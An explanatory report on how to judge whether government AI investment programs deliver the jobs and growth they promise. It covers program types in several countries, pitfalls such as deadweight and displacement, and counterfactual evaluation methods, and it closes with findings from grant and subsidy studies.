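# Measuring whether public AI investment programs deliver their promised benefits

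## What do governments promise when they invest in AI?

Public AI investment programs spend government money on the development or use of artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that do work such as recognising images, writing text and code, or forecasting demand. The money pays for researchers, chips, projects inside private firms and software for civil servants. Ministers usually announce it with a figure for the jobs, growth or savings they expect. Canada once projected 50,000 jobs from its innovation clusters, and British ministers have quoted a £400 billion gain to the economy from AI. When Mark Carney launched a new national AI strategy in June 2026, the press release (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) included targets of 250,000 new AI-related jobs and C$200 billion of additional growth over five years.

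### The main kinds of program

Research institutes and chairs are the closest to ordinary science funding. A chair is a funded post that lets a university recruit or keep a senior researcher. Since 2017, Canada has paid for AI chairs and three national institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. The first phase, from 2017 to 2022, had C$125 million, according to the *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department in charge. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the plan that Carney launched, ISED promises to increase the number of chairs from 130 to nearly 200 and to provide C$130 million for commercialization programs at the institutes, including help for researchers who want to found companies.

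Other programs give money to firms. A grant usually covers part of a project's cost, and the firm pays the rest. A voucher is a smaller sum that the firm can spend only on something specific, such as advice or computing time. Canada is putting C$500 million into its Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative, through which regional development agencies help businesses adopt AI and bring AI products to market. The UK opened a £200 million fund with similar aims in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026). Governments also buy shares in firms. In October, HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, added £60 million to a fund that invests directly in British AI companies, according to its announcement *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

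A cluster program supports a group of firms, universities and public bodies in one place or industry, in the hope that they will learn from each other and attract others like them. The South Korean city of Gwangju has spent 430 billion won on the first phase of an AI cluster, including a data centre and a driving simulator. The second phase has a budget of 600 billion won over five years from 2026. Asia Business Daily's *Gwangju City Finalizes Exemption from Preliminary Feasibility Study* (2025) reports that this phase is projected to result in 6,281 jobs, or about 96 million won per promised job. The national government exempted the project from the feasibility study that large public projects in Korea must normally pass, though a state research institute was still to review the plan.

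Governments also buy or subsidise computing power, because training and running AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which few universities or small firms can afford. Canada's Budget 2025 proposed C$925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure, but the government had already set aside C$800 million of that in 2024, so only about C$126 million was new (MobileSyrup, 2025). The Dais (2025), a Canadian policy institute, estimated that almost 90 percent of the budget's direct AI funding was not new money, so adding up announcements would count some dollars twice. A separate scheme, the C$300 million AI Compute Access Fund, helps smaller firms pay for computing. In May 2026 the Government of Canada (2026) announced C$66 million from the fund for 44 projects, an average of C$1.5 million each, and the June strategy adds another C$700 million.

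The British approach to data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, relies less on grants. According to the UK government's *AI Growth Zones* (2025), these zones offer developers better access to power and support with planning. The visible budget is small. Ministers told the UK Parliament of an initial £5 million per site for local communities, or £25 million for the first five zones. The government also offers cheaper electricity in some locations, priority in the queue for grid connections, and easier planning rules. These measures have costs too, but they are not listed in a budget for the zones. In return, the government expects up to 15,000 jobs and at least £28 billion of private investment, according to another statement to the UK Parliament. The UK government promised more than 3,400 jobs from the Lanarkshire zone alone in August 2026, when the state-owned National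 Wealth Fund invested in its expansion.

Finally, governments buy AI for their own staff, promising higher productivity, better services and sometimes savings. Australia has budgeted A$225.2 million over four years for AI in its public service, according to the Australian Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a briefing for parliamentary budget hearings. About three-quarters, A$166.4 million, goes to a shared platform and a chat assistant called GovAI Chat. The news agency AAP reported that the May 2026 budget listed many AI trials across agencies, and that the government expected some of them to save hundreds of millions of dollars.

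### Why governments might need to pay

Firms already have a reason to invest in whatever will make them money, so why should taxpayers help fund those investments? Czarnitzki's (2023) *Guidebook for conducting counterfactual impact evaluations of State aid schemes*, written for the European Commission, gives the two standard answers.

The first is that a firm cannot keep secret everything it learns from developing a successful product. Rivals imitate the product, and customers gain as competition lowers the price. The firm that paid for the research therefore collects only part of the return. Since it compares its own return with its own cost, it will turn down some projects that would have been well worth doing for the country as a whole. Economists call these effects spillovers, meaning benefits or costs that reach people or firms outside the program or project.

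The second answer is that research is hard to finance. A bank knows less about a project than the firm does, so it charges extra for the risk or asks for collateral. A factory can serve as collateral because the bank can sell it, but most research spending goes to wages, which leave nothing to sell. According to OECD statistics cited by Czarnitzki, wages and other running costs made up 93 percent of business research spending in Germany and Spain in 2019, 90 percent in Italy and 87 percent in France. Young and small technology firms suffer most because they have little cash and no track record to show a lender.

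Both answers are respectable economics, but neither shows that a given program works. Suppose a research project costs €10 million and would earn the firm €8 million, but is worth €15 million to society, including the gains to rivals and customers. The firm will not do it without help. A grant of €2 million makes the project just worthwhile for the firm, and society gains €5 million overall. Now suppose the firm has another project that also costs €10 million but will earn it €12 million. The firm would fund this one itself. If it gets the €2 million grant anyway, its profit doubles from €2 million to €4 million, and the country gets no additional research.

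The funding agency can judge projects only from their application forms, and a project that needs no help may well look stronger than one that does. Czarnitzki argues that firms have every incentive to apply with ideas they would have carried out anyway, and that officials find it difficult to identify these ideas. In the worst case, which economists call "full crowding-out", firms replace their own money with the same amount of public money and do no additional research. How far a real scheme falls short of the ideal depends on its eligibility rules, its selection criteria, the share of costs it covers and the other subsidies available, so one can usually judge effectiveness only case by case.

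The argument was made for research, and it fits an institute that publishes its findings better than it fits a subsidy for *using* AI. *Scale AI (Canada)*, a case study of Canada's national AI cluster by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a project in which a crane company, Guay, and a software firm, Vooban, built a system to assign cranes and crews to jobs. Most of the gain from better scheduling presumably goes to Guay, so it had a reason to pay for the software without a subsidy. There may still be spillovers if Vooban sells an improved version to others or if competitors see that the system works, but an evaluator would have to find them.

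ISED makes a different case for subsidising adoption. It cites a Statistics Canada finding that 78 percent of businesses that do not use AI see no benefit in it for the goods or services they provide, and it treats this as a "translation problem" to be solved with advice and examples. That may be right for many of these businesses, but some may have correctly concluded that AI is not yet worth its price to them, in which case raising the adoption rate would waste money. The 78 percent figure does not distinguish between these two explanations.

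### From money spent to people better off

Evaluators distinguish a program's inputs from three levels of results. *Inputs* are the money and staff time a government spends. *Outputs* are what the money directly buys, such as people trained, projects funded or chips installed. *Outcomes* are changes in how firms, workers or offices perform, such as changes in sales, productivity or waiting times. *Wider welfare* is whether the country's people are better off overall, counting everyone's gains and losses, including those of taxpayers.

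Each step can fail while the one before it succeeds. An employee can finish an AI course and return to a job that doesn't use what the course taught. The OECD found a similar problem at Scale AI, where many small and mid-sized firms struggled to turn a successful pilot into everyday use because they had old computer systems or lacked people to manage the change.

Governments make their promises about the later steps. ISED's strategy targets a 3 percent rise in GDP, worth nearly C$200 billion, and a rise in business adoption of AI from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034. Adoption is between an output and an outcome, while GDP and jobs are the main benefits offered to the public. The wording is less precise than the numbers. ISED promises to "help create up to 250,000 new jobs" by 2031 in one place and projects "over 250,000" in another, so the same figure is the maximum in one place and the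 minimum in the other. The phrase "help create" also leaves unclear how many of the jobs would result from the strategy.

Progress reports mostly cover the earlier steps. Scale AI's *Corporate Plan 2026-2027* (2026) lists eight goals for the previous year, and the numerical ones concern money committed and projects or companies supported. The cluster counted 44 approved industry projects, 72 start-ups and 805 trained employees. Its goal for hospitals was to commit up to C$5 million. It committed C$10 million and marked the goal as "exceeded", which treats spending twice the planned amount as a success in itself. The OECD's table for the cluster similarly counts 162 projects and 50,000 people trained, but its figures of C$7 billion of value by 2030 and 9,800 jobs by 2028 are expectations.

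Britain and Australia show the same pattern as Canada. The law firm CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) summarises the British government's report on the first year of its AI plan, whose headline figure is that ministers had met 38 of 50 commitments. *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?*, by Dods Political Intelligence, notes that the investment and jobs figures for the growth zones mainly describe commitments. The Australian briefing records that over 19,000 public servants had completed a basic AI course and that 42 agencies had appointed a chief AI officer. Five of the 15 initiatives in Australia's plan were complete by May 2026, and all five are policies, guidance, procurement documents or a computing service that agencies can now use.

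There are decent reasons for this. Outputs come first, are easy to count, and are under the control of a program's managers, whereas productivity may take years to change and depends on much else. Scale AI also plans to record productivity gains and cost reductions from its projects in 2026–27, and the Australian Department of Finance is designing measures for individual uses of AI. But a measured improvement would not show that a program caused it, because AI is spreading with or without these programs. ISED itself cites a forecast that AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3 to 1.1 percent a year "even before the Strategy's impacts". Over five years that compounds to between 1.5 and 5.6 percent. The strategy's target of 3 percent falls within that range, so if hours worked stay the same, GDP could rise by the promised amount even if the strategy contributed nothing.

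### What is left of 100 jobs

In a made-up example, a program gives grants to AI companies and reports that they have created 100 jobs. This is the *gross benefit*, the figure one has to subtract from, and it counts everything linked to the program.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened at the same companies over the same years without the grants. *Deadweight* is activity the program paid for that would have happened regardless. If 40 of the 100 jobs would have existed without the grants, because the companies were growing anyway, those 40 are deadweight. The other 60 jobs exist at these companies only because of the program, and they are its *additionality*.

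The companies do not operate alone, however. Suppose that 20 of the 60 jobs came at the expense of rivals, which lost customers or engineers to the subsidised firms and shrank accordingly. This is *displacement*. The country as a whole has gained

100 − 40 − 20 = 40 jobs

before anyone counts spillovers and cost. How much displacement there is depends on where one draws the boundary. If the rivals are in another province, the 20 jobs are a real gain to the province that paid for them and no gain to Canada.

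Spillovers can raise or lower the figure. Engineers trained at a subsidised company may leave to start their own firms, or the subsidised companies may bid up salaries until a hospital can no longer hire a data analyst. If the grants came to C$10 million, the program paid C$100,000 for each job it reported and C$250,000 for each of the 40 that remain. The *net benefit* is the reported benefit minus deadweight, displacement and cost, plus spillovers. Calculating it in full requires putting a money value on the jobs. That value is less than the full salary, since most of the people hired would otherwise have been doing something else useful.

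Published figures are often gross. The headline benefit of the second phase of Gwangju's AI cluster is 1.5 trillion won, which seems to be the sum of two projections in the Asia Business Daily article, 983.1 billion won of production and 494.2 billion won of value added. Value added is the part of production that remains after firms have paid their suppliers, so the sum counts it twice. Value added alone is about a third of the headline figure and less than the 600 billion won budget. The cluster could still be a good investment, because its technology may bring later benefits that the projection leaves out.

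In the grant example, the program's managers can check the 100 jobs against the companies' payrolls, but they cannot look up the 40 that would have existed anyway, because nobody can observe the same company in the same year both with and without a grant.

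## How can anyone know what would have happened without the program?

Nobody can know what would have happened to a single company without the program, but evaluators can estimate the average for a group of supported companies by using companies that got no support as stand-ins. The methods differ in where the stand-ins come from and what evaluators must assume about them.

Czarnitzki writes the quantity that evaluators want as

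effect = E(Y₁ | S = 1) − E(Y₀ | S = 1)

Y₁ is a firm's outcome with support, such as its spending on research and development (R&D), and Y₀ is the same firm's outcome without support. S = 1 marks the firms that got support, and E( … | S = 1) is the average among them. The firms' accounts supply E(Y₁ | S = 1). E(Y₀ | S = 1) is the counterfactual, the average outcome those firms would have had without support.

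It is tempting to use the average among unsupported firms, E(Y₀ | S = 0), in its place. The observed gap between the groups then equals

effect + [E(Y₀ | S = 1) − E(Y₀ | S = 0)]

Selection bias is the gap between funded and unfunded firms that would have existed if the program had never run. For R&D grants it is probably positive. Firms apply because they have ideas, and officials prefer applicants with a good record, so the winners would have spent more on R&D than a random firm even without a grant.

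Frontier Economics' *Rapid Evidence Review of Counterfactual Methodologies to Evaluate Research & Innovation Programmes* (2024), commissioned by the public funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), ranks methods on the five-level Maryland scale. Random assignment is at level 5, designs that use cutoffs or instrumental variables are at level 4, difference-in-differences and synthetic control are at level 3, and a bare before-and-after comparison is at level 1. These ranks apply to well-run studies, so a badly run randomized study can be less reliable than a careful one at level 3.

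### Lotteries

The surest way to remove selection bias is to draw lots among eligible applicants. Winners and losers then have similar ideas, managers and prospects on average, and are also alike in ways nobody measured. Apart from chance differences, which tend to shrink as the number of firms grows, selection bias is zero, and the program's effect is the winners' average outcome minus the losers'.

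Britain ran such a lottery from 2012 to 2016 for vouchers of up to £5,000, which small firms could spend on outside experts. According to Frontier Economics, over 6,600 firms applied in the ten rounds studied and about 3,100 won, but only 2,000 redeemed their voucher. Comparing only those 2,000 with the losers would have reintroduced selection bias, because those firms were smaller and more likely to have chosen a supplier already. For their main estimates, the researchers therefore compared all winners with all losers, an "intention-to-treat" comparison that measures the effect of being offered a voucher.

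One more step leads from the offer to the voucher itself:

effect of use = (winners' average outcome − losers' average outcome) ÷ (share of winners using a voucher − share of losers using one)

Suppose that 30 percent of lottery winners and 26 percent of losers launch a new product, and that two-thirds of winners and no losers use a voucher. The offer raised the launch rate by 4 percentage points. If the whole increase came from firms that used the voucher, the effect on them was 4 ÷ ⅔ = 6 points. The lottery serves as an *instrumental variable*, something that affects a firm's outcome only by changing whether it gets support. The calculation would be wrong if winning itself helped firms, for example if some impressed investors with a voucher they never used.

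Without a lottery, good instruments are rare, since most things that bring a firm into a program also affect how well it does. Frontier Economics describes a study of Colombian manufacturers that used the share of skilled workers in an earlier period as an instrument for the current share. The estimated effect of R&D on innovation was nearly 70 percent higher with the instrument than without it. This estimate depends on the assumption that earlier hiring affects innovation only through the current share of skilled workers, which may not hold, because people hired two years ago may only now be finishing their projects.

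Applicants who lose a lottery have little reason to answer surveys, and the voucher study ended up with 1,107 winners and only 356 losers. Agencies also dislike giving large sums to weaker applicants by chance, and help tailored to each firm is hard to test as a single treatment. Frontier Economics searched specifically for randomised evaluations of research and innovation programs and found only the voucher study.

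### Cutoffs

Many agencies score applications and fund those above a cutoff, which creates something close to a lottery among applicants near it. If the cutoff is 75, a firm with 76 points probably resembles one with 74, but only the first gets a grant. A *regression discontinuity* study compares firms just above the cutoff with those just below it. The Italian region of Emilia-Romagna, for example, funded research projects that scored at least 75 out of 100, and two economists later used that cutoff to study patenting.

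Suppose an agency with the same cutoff has equally many applicants in four groups:

| Average score | Funded? | Average growth in R&D spending |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | €20,000 |
| 70 | No | €40,000 |
| 80 | Yes | €90,000 |
| 90 | Yes | €110,000 |

Comparing all funded with all rejected applicants gives €100,000 − €30,000 = €70,000. Using only the two groups next to the line gives €90,000 − €40,000 = €50,000. This is still too high, because the groups are ten points apart and growth rises by €2,000 per point on both sides. If one extends each trend to a score of 75, the rejected applicants reach €50,000 and the funded ones start from €80,000. The jump at the cutoff, €30,000, is the estimated effect. In practice a regression does the same job:

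Y = a + τD + b(X − c) + dD(X − c) + error

X is the score, c is the cutoff, and D equals 1 for funded firms and 0 for others. The coefficient b is the slope below the cutoff, d is the change in slope above it, and τ is the jump at the cutoff.

The estimate is right if outcomes would have risen smoothly through the cutoff without any grants. That fails if reviewers who know the cutoff raise their favourites' scores above it, or if the agency steers firms that just missed it towards another program. Evaluators check whether firms on both sides were similar beforehand and whether outcomes also jump at false cutoffs, where the chance of getting a grant doesn't change. They also vary the range of scores they use, since a narrow range leaves few firms and a wide one includes dissimilar firms. If officials made exceptions to the rule, evaluators can use scoring above the cutoff as an instrument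 for getting the grant.

Even a sound estimate applies only to applicants who scored near the funding cutoff. An applicant with 95 points may already have had willing investors, so the estimated effect can be large at the cutoff of 75 even if much of the money for the highest scorers pays for work that would have happened anyway.

### Similar firms

Where there was neither a lottery nor a strict cutoff, evaluators can look for unsupported firms that resemble the supported ones. In *matching*, they pair each supported firm with the unsupported firm closest to it in characteristics such as size, age, industry and past patents, then average the differences in outcomes. Close matches are scarce when there are many characteristics, so evaluators often estimate each firm's probability of taking part given its characteristics X, the *propensity score* P(S = 1 | X), and pair firms with similar scores.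 They drop supported firms that have no close match, so the result may no longer cover the whole program.

Czarnitzki uses simulated data to show how selection bias can hide part of an effect. The 145 supported firms spend 6.0 percent of their sales on R&D and the 1,055 unsupported firms spend 5.45 percent, a gap of 0.55 percentage points. But the supported firms are larger, and larger firms in the example spend a smaller share of sales on R&D. After matching on size, 137 supported firms average 5.96 percent and the unsupported firms matched to them average 4.36 percent. This raises the estimated effect to 1.6 percentage points, almost three times the original gap.

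Matching works only if chance alone decides which of two firms with the same recorded characteristics gets support, and no test can confirm this. An ambitious manager, for example, may be more likely both to apply and to expand, but business registers do not record ambition. Machine learning cannot balance supported and unsupported firms on unrecorded characteristics either, although Fantechi and Cusimano (2026), in *The counterfactual challenge*, found that it balanced the two groups better than conventional matching when there were many characteristics to consider.

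### Changes over time

If the ambitious manager was there both before and after the grant, looking at changes instead of levels can remove much of the problem. *Difference-in-differences* is the method that Frontier Economics found most often in evaluations of research and innovation programs:

effect = (supported after − supported before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose that subsidised AI firms grew from an average of 20 employees to 29, while similar firms without a subsidy grew from 10 to 14. The estimated effect is

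(29 − 20) − (14 − 10) = 5 employees per firm

A before-and-after comparison would have given 9, and a comparison of the final levels would have given 15.

The method requires *parallel trends*, meaning that without the program, the average supported firm would also have added 4 employees and reached 24. But for the comparison firms, adding 4 employees meant growing by 40 percent. If the supported firms would also have grown by 40 percent without the program, they would have reached 28 on average, and the effect is 1 employee per firm instead of 5. For 100 firms, the same data then give an estimate of 100 jobs instead of 500.

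Earlier years can help to choose between the two. Evaluators check whether the groups moved in parallel before the program, and whether the method finds an "effect" in years when the program could not have had one. In an East German study that Frontier Economics describes, the supported firms' R&D spending, staff and turnover were already on a different path before the subsidies began. Even groups that moved in parallel before might not have continued to do so, since an agency may pick firms just as demand for their product takes off. Evaluators can allow for this by reporting a range. If the gap between the groups never shifted by more than 2 employees in earlier periods of the same length, and they assume it would not have shifted by more this time without the program, the effect in the example lies between 3 and 7 employees, before allowing for chance.

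A better comparison group also makes parallel trends easier to believe. Evaluators of Smart, a British grant scheme, compared grant winners mainly with firms whose applications had passed the quality threshold but went unfunded because the budget was too small. Like the winners, those firms had planned a project and wanted to grow.

Sometimes a government supports only one city or a handful of large firms. *Synthetic control* then builds a comparison out of several unsupported ones:

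effect in year t = Y(t) − [w₁Y₁(t) + w₂Y₂(t) + …]

Y(t) is now the supported city's outcome, and Y₁(t), Y₂(t) and so on are the other cities' outcomes. The weights w are zero or positive, add up to 1, and make the mixture of other cities follow the supported city as closely as possible before the program. For example, a mixture of 60 percent city 1 and 40 percent city 2 might track the supported city well for the ten years before the program. If the supported city then reaches 118 AI firms and the mixture reaches 110, the program's estimated effect is 8 firms.

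HM Treasury's *Magenta Book*, the evaluation guidance that the UK government (2026) revised in May, suggests this method for places, because governments choose places for unusual strengths or weaknesses and ordinary comparisons are hard to find. Sometimes no mixture fits, as when a capital is ahead of all the smaller cities that could be blended to match it. A French study of four large firms in a program of research institutes drew on 22 other firms and found a good match for only three of the four. It estimated that the program raised R&D at one, had no effect at another and lowered it at the third. With a single firm or city, it is also hard to rule out that something else happened there at the same time, such as a big employer moving in.

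### Places that join at different dates

Programs often spread in waves. China, for instance, named its AI pilot zones over several years. Researchers have usually analysed such a rollout with one regression, called *two-way fixed effects*:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + βDᵢₜ + error

Here αᵢ captures permanent differences between places, λₜ captures changes common to all places in year t, and Dᵢₜ equals 1 once place i has joined. The coefficient β can misstate the program's effect when places join at different times. *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (Goodman-Bacon, working paper 2018, final version 2021) proved that β is a weighted average of all the simple two-group, before-and-after comparisons in the data. Some of these use places that joined early as the comparison group for places that joined later. If the early places are still gaining from the program, the regression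 subtracts those gains from the estimated effect.

Suppose two cities would each have stayed at 100 AI firms without the program. The program adds 10 firms in a city's first year and 20 more in its second.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A, joins in year 2 | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| City B, joins in year 3 | 100 | 100 | 110 |

From year 1 to year 2, A gains 10 firms and B gains none, so the comparison correctly gives +10. From year 2 to year 3, B gains 10 but A gains 20, so the comparison gives −10. The regression weights the two comparisons equally here, so β is zero. But the true effects, 10 and 30 in A and 10 in B, average 16.7.

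Goodman-Bacon also reanalysed a study of American states that introduced unilateral divorce at different dates. The regression estimate was about 3 fewer suicides per million women, but the average effect after the reforms was closer to 5 fewer.

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, which also reached its final form in 2021, avoid the problem by never using an already supported place for comparison. They estimate a separate effect for each group of places that joined in period g, in each period t from then on. In the simplest case, without adjustments for other characteristics, this is

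ATT(g, t) = E(Yₜ − Y₍g₋₁₎ | joined in g) − E(Yₜ − Y₍g₋₁₎ | never joined)

ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated", and g − 1 is the last period before the group joined. The evaluator then averages these effects, using weights that suit the question. If a third city never joined and stayed at 100 firms, the method recovers effects of 10 and 30 for A and 10 for B.

When every place eventually joins, those still waiting can serve as the comparison group, but only until they join. Without the third city, the example has just one usable estimate, for A's first year. Goodman-Bacon (2019), in the plain-language guide *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing*, points out that such comparisons have a short follow-up and cannot measure the effect on the last group to join. Goodman-Bacon also recommends showing the effect separately for each year since joining,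 which works well if many places never joined. All of these corrections still require parallel trends.

To see how often the problem changes a result, Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to reanalyse 1,430 specifications from 116 economics papers. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, which averages clean comparisons, reversed the sign of the estimate in 14.9 percent of cases. Imputation, which predicts each counterfactual from data on places not yet supported, reversed it in 12.0 percent. Much of this was noise. After allowing for it, Hull put the probability of a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign at 2.4 percent for the first method and 0.7 percent for the second. The newer methods were also less precise, with standard errors on average 40 and 9 percent larger, respectively.

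Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, repeated the exercise for business journals and found more disagreement. Signs flipped in 25.1 and 18.0 percent of comparisons, though each figure is based on fewer than 30 papers. Most of the disagreement came from a few papers, from data where firms enter and leave, and from rollouts that covered everyone. Programs for AI firms are likely to have the last two features, since start-ups come and go and governments tend to extend popular schemes to everyone. Hull's figures may therefore be too optimistic for these programs.

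### Comparison firms that the program affects

All of these methods need comparison firms that the program left alone. If it did not, as Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, shows,

difference-in-differences estimate = effect on supported firms − average effect on comparison firms

In the earlier 100-job example, the grants added 60 jobs at the supported companies, 20 of them at the expense of rivals. If an evaluator used an equal number of these rivals as the comparison group, the estimate would be 60 − (−20) = 80 jobs, twice the 40 that the country gained. Beneficial spillovers make the estimate too low. If the rivals had learned from the supported companies and added 20 jobs, the estimate would be 40 when the country had gained 80. Choosing recipients by lottery does not prevent such errors, because the losers may compete with the winners.

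Butts suggests that benefits spreading to nearby areas may explain why two studies disagreed about American Empowerment Zones, which gave businesses incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods. One study compared the zones with places whose applications had failed, most of them far away, and found that poverty fell significantly. The other compared the zones with areas within 1,000 feet of them and found no significant effect. If those nearby areas also benefited, the second study understated the gain.

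To detect such effects, researchers can sort unsupported firms into rings by their distance from supported ones. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) sets out a regression of this kind. In terms of each firm's change in outcome, it is

ΔY = a + βD + δ₁R₁ + δ₂R₂ + … + error

The program's effect on nearby firms can be estimated by grouping unsupported firms into rings by their distance from supported firms. Firms beyond the last ring are the comparison group, since the program should not affect them. Suppose that, relative to these distant firms, 100 supported firms gain 8 jobs each, 200 unsupported firms within 20 miles lose 3 each, and unsupported firms between 20 and 40 miles away show no change. The net gain is 800 − 600 = 200 jobs, a quarter of the 800 gained at supported firms.

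An agency can also vary the share of firms it supports from region to region. It might choose regions by lot to have none, a quarter or three-quarters of their eligible firms funded, then choose the firms by lot too. It would then compare the *unfunded* firms across regions. If they add 5 employees on average where nobody got a grant, 4 where a quarter did and 2 where three-quarters did, the grants are displacing jobs. Butts describes the basic version, which compares firms in partly supported clusters with firms in clusters that got no support. This version requires clusters that do not affect each other.

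That condition is hard to meet in software, where a firm's closest rival may be in another province. Butts notes that distance can also be measured along a supply chain or network, which would fit AI firms better than miles. But if a program raises AI engineers' salaries across the country, it affects every comparison firm there.

### Too few projects

Even with a perfect comparison group, chance can swamp the answer. A standard approximation for the number of projects needed in each group is

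n = 7.84 × (σ₁² + σ₀²) ÷ δ²

Here δ is the effect the study aims to detect, and the standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀ measure how widely outcomes vary with and without support. The factor 7.84, which is (1.96 + 0.84)², gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of size δ and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect.

The required sample size may be manageable for a program in which firms adopt ordinary software. If the effect is €20,000 per firm and the standard deviation is €50,000 in both groups, the sample-size formula gives 98 firms per group.

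Research projects are different, because a few successes can account for most of the return. Suppose a project earns either €20 million or nothing, and the program doubles the chance of success from 5 to 10 percent. The average return rises from €1 million to €2 million, so δ is 1. In millions of euros, σ₁² is 36 and σ₀² is 19, so

n = 7.84 × (36 + 19) ÷ 1² ≈ 430 projects in each group

The 44 projects announced for Canada's AI Compute Access Fund are about a tenth of that number. With 40 projects in each group, the expected result is four successes among the funded projects and two among the comparison projects. The comparison projects would do at least as well by luck in about one evaluation in four. The margin of error on the difference in average returns would be plus or minus roughly €2.3 million, more than twice the effect. An evaluation would therefore probably find "no significant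 effect" even if the program had doubled the success rate, and the government could learn very little from that result.

An evaluator can partly address this problem by pooling several rounds, or by measuring something more common than a commercial hit, such as a working prototype, and then arguing separately that prototypes lead to sales. Removing extreme results makes the average steadier, but here the whole benefit comes from those results. Frontier Economics, citing a paper by Dalziel, notes that evaluations of business support programs need very large samples because the programs aim to produce exceptional firms.

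### No comparison group at all

If a government launches a program nationwide on one day, or supports every firm that qualifies, there may be no comparable group outside the program. Evaluators then usually turn to *theory-based evaluation*. They write down each step by which the program is supposed to work, along with other possible explanations for the result, and look for evidence that would distinguish between these explanations.

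Evaluators could study the crane-scheduling software that Canada's AI cluster helped fund at Guay this way. If board papers show that the company had approved the full project before it applied, the subsidy was probably deadweight. If the board had rejected the project as too expensive, that is evidence of additionality. Evaluators could use work logs to check whether idle hours fell at the times and places where crews began using the software, and order books to check whether a change in demand explains the fall. Such evidence can be convincing about one project and can show why the software helped, which a difference between two averages cannot.

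When there are only a few dozen projects to study, researchers can use *qualitative comparative analysis*. They record which conditions each project met, such as good data or an experienced manager, and look for combinations that regularly accompany success. The results depend heavily on how the researchers classify each case, and the patterns may not hold elsewhere.

HM Treasury warns that theory-based approaches typically do not produce a single numerical estimate of impact. Without one, a government cannot say how many of 100 reported jobs would have existed without the program, or whether the benefits exceeded the cost. Much of the evidence may also come from people who received the money. Frontier Economics describes a Danish evaluation of research grants in which more than nine in ten recipients said the grant had given them the chance to produce very novel results. A comparison with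 rejected applicants found only limited evidence that recipients published more or were cited more. Both findings may be true, since novel work can go uncited for years, but the survey alone would have made the program look like a clear success.

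## What have evaluations of research grants and tax credits found?

In several good studies, small or young firms increased their research or investment when the government subsidised it, while large, established firms took the money and changed little. Large firms get most of the money, so the result per dollar is usually less impressive than the result per firm.

### Early and late grants to American energy firms

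The US Department of Energy runs one branch of Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a federal program for firms with fewer than 500 employees. In 2013 a firm could win up to $150,000 to test an idea over about nine months, then apply for up to $1 million to develop it over two years. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, followed over 4,500 firms that applied for grants in energy efficiency, renewables and fossil fuels between 1995 and 2013. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition before they knew how many would get money. The average competition had 11 applicants and fewer than two awards. Howell compared the firms that just won with those that just lost.

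Firms that won a first award went on to have about 2.5 times as many patents as those that lost, with each patent weighted by the number of later patents that cite it. Howell summarizes this as an increase of about 250 percent, but it is an increase of 150 percent. A second regression, which gives less weight to a few heavily cited firms, gives an increase of only about 30 percent, so it is clearer that the award had a positive effect than how large the effect was.

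Winners also had about 19 percent more employees and 15 percent more revenue than they would have had without the award. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an early draft, reports that the award raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent. The published article, *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), also reports that the chance roughly doubled.

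The second award looks much weaker. Too few firms applied in each competition for Howell to compare firms that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost, so she used an ordinary regression, which would overstate the effect if officials picked the better firms. Even so, she found no significant effect on employment, payroll, revenue or wages. Citation-weighted patents doubled among firms with no earlier awards. But when Howell estimated both awards' effects together, each multiplied patents by about 1.4, and the second award costs nearly seven times as much as the first.

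In 2012 the department spent $38 million on 257 first awards and $112 million on 111 second awards. The $112 million would have paid for about 750 more first awards, but Howell does not go as far as recommending that change. Some firms may apply for the first award only because it can lead to the second, and firms with a second award may be too busy bringing a product to market to file patents. Many successful firms also never apply for the second award, including 55 percent of the first-award winners that raised venture capital within two years.

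Officials do not seem to have been good at identifying the firms that a grant would help. The best predictor of a high rank was having won SBIR awards from other agencies, yet the grant had no significant effect on patenting at firms with such awards. The grant led firms no more than two years old to produce 12 times as many patents over the next three years as they would have without it, but Howell found no significant effect at firms aged ten or more.

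These are gains at the winning firms. The net gain to the country may be smaller, because some of the investors and engineers the winners attracted might otherwise have gone to other energy firms. Howell also could not see what firms spent the grants on or which patents came from the funded work.

### Subsidies in Italy and Britain

A study in northern Italy found a similar split by firm size. Officials scored research proposals and funded those above a threshold. *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?* (Bronzini and Iachini, 2014) compared firms on either side of the threshold and found no significant increase in investment for the sample as a whole. But a conference version of the study (Bronzini and Iachini, 2012) estimated that small firms raised their investment by about the amount of the subsidy, while larger firms did not raise it at all. A small firm that receives €100,000 and invests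 €100,000 more has spent the whole subsidy on additional investment but added none of its own money.

A British program, Regional Selective Assistance, subsidised investment in certain areas. Governments tend to choose such areas because they are doing badly, so a simple comparison with other areas could make a useful subsidy look harmful. To avoid this problem, Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, used an instrumental variable based on changes in the European rules that determine which areas qualify. When these rules change, an area can gain or lose eligibility for reasons unrelated to its recent performance. The researchers found that raising the maximum subsidy by ten percentage points increased manufacturing employment by 10 percent, with the whole effect coming from small firms. Existing firms invested and hired more but did not become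 more productive, so the study supports a promise of jobs but not of higher productivity.

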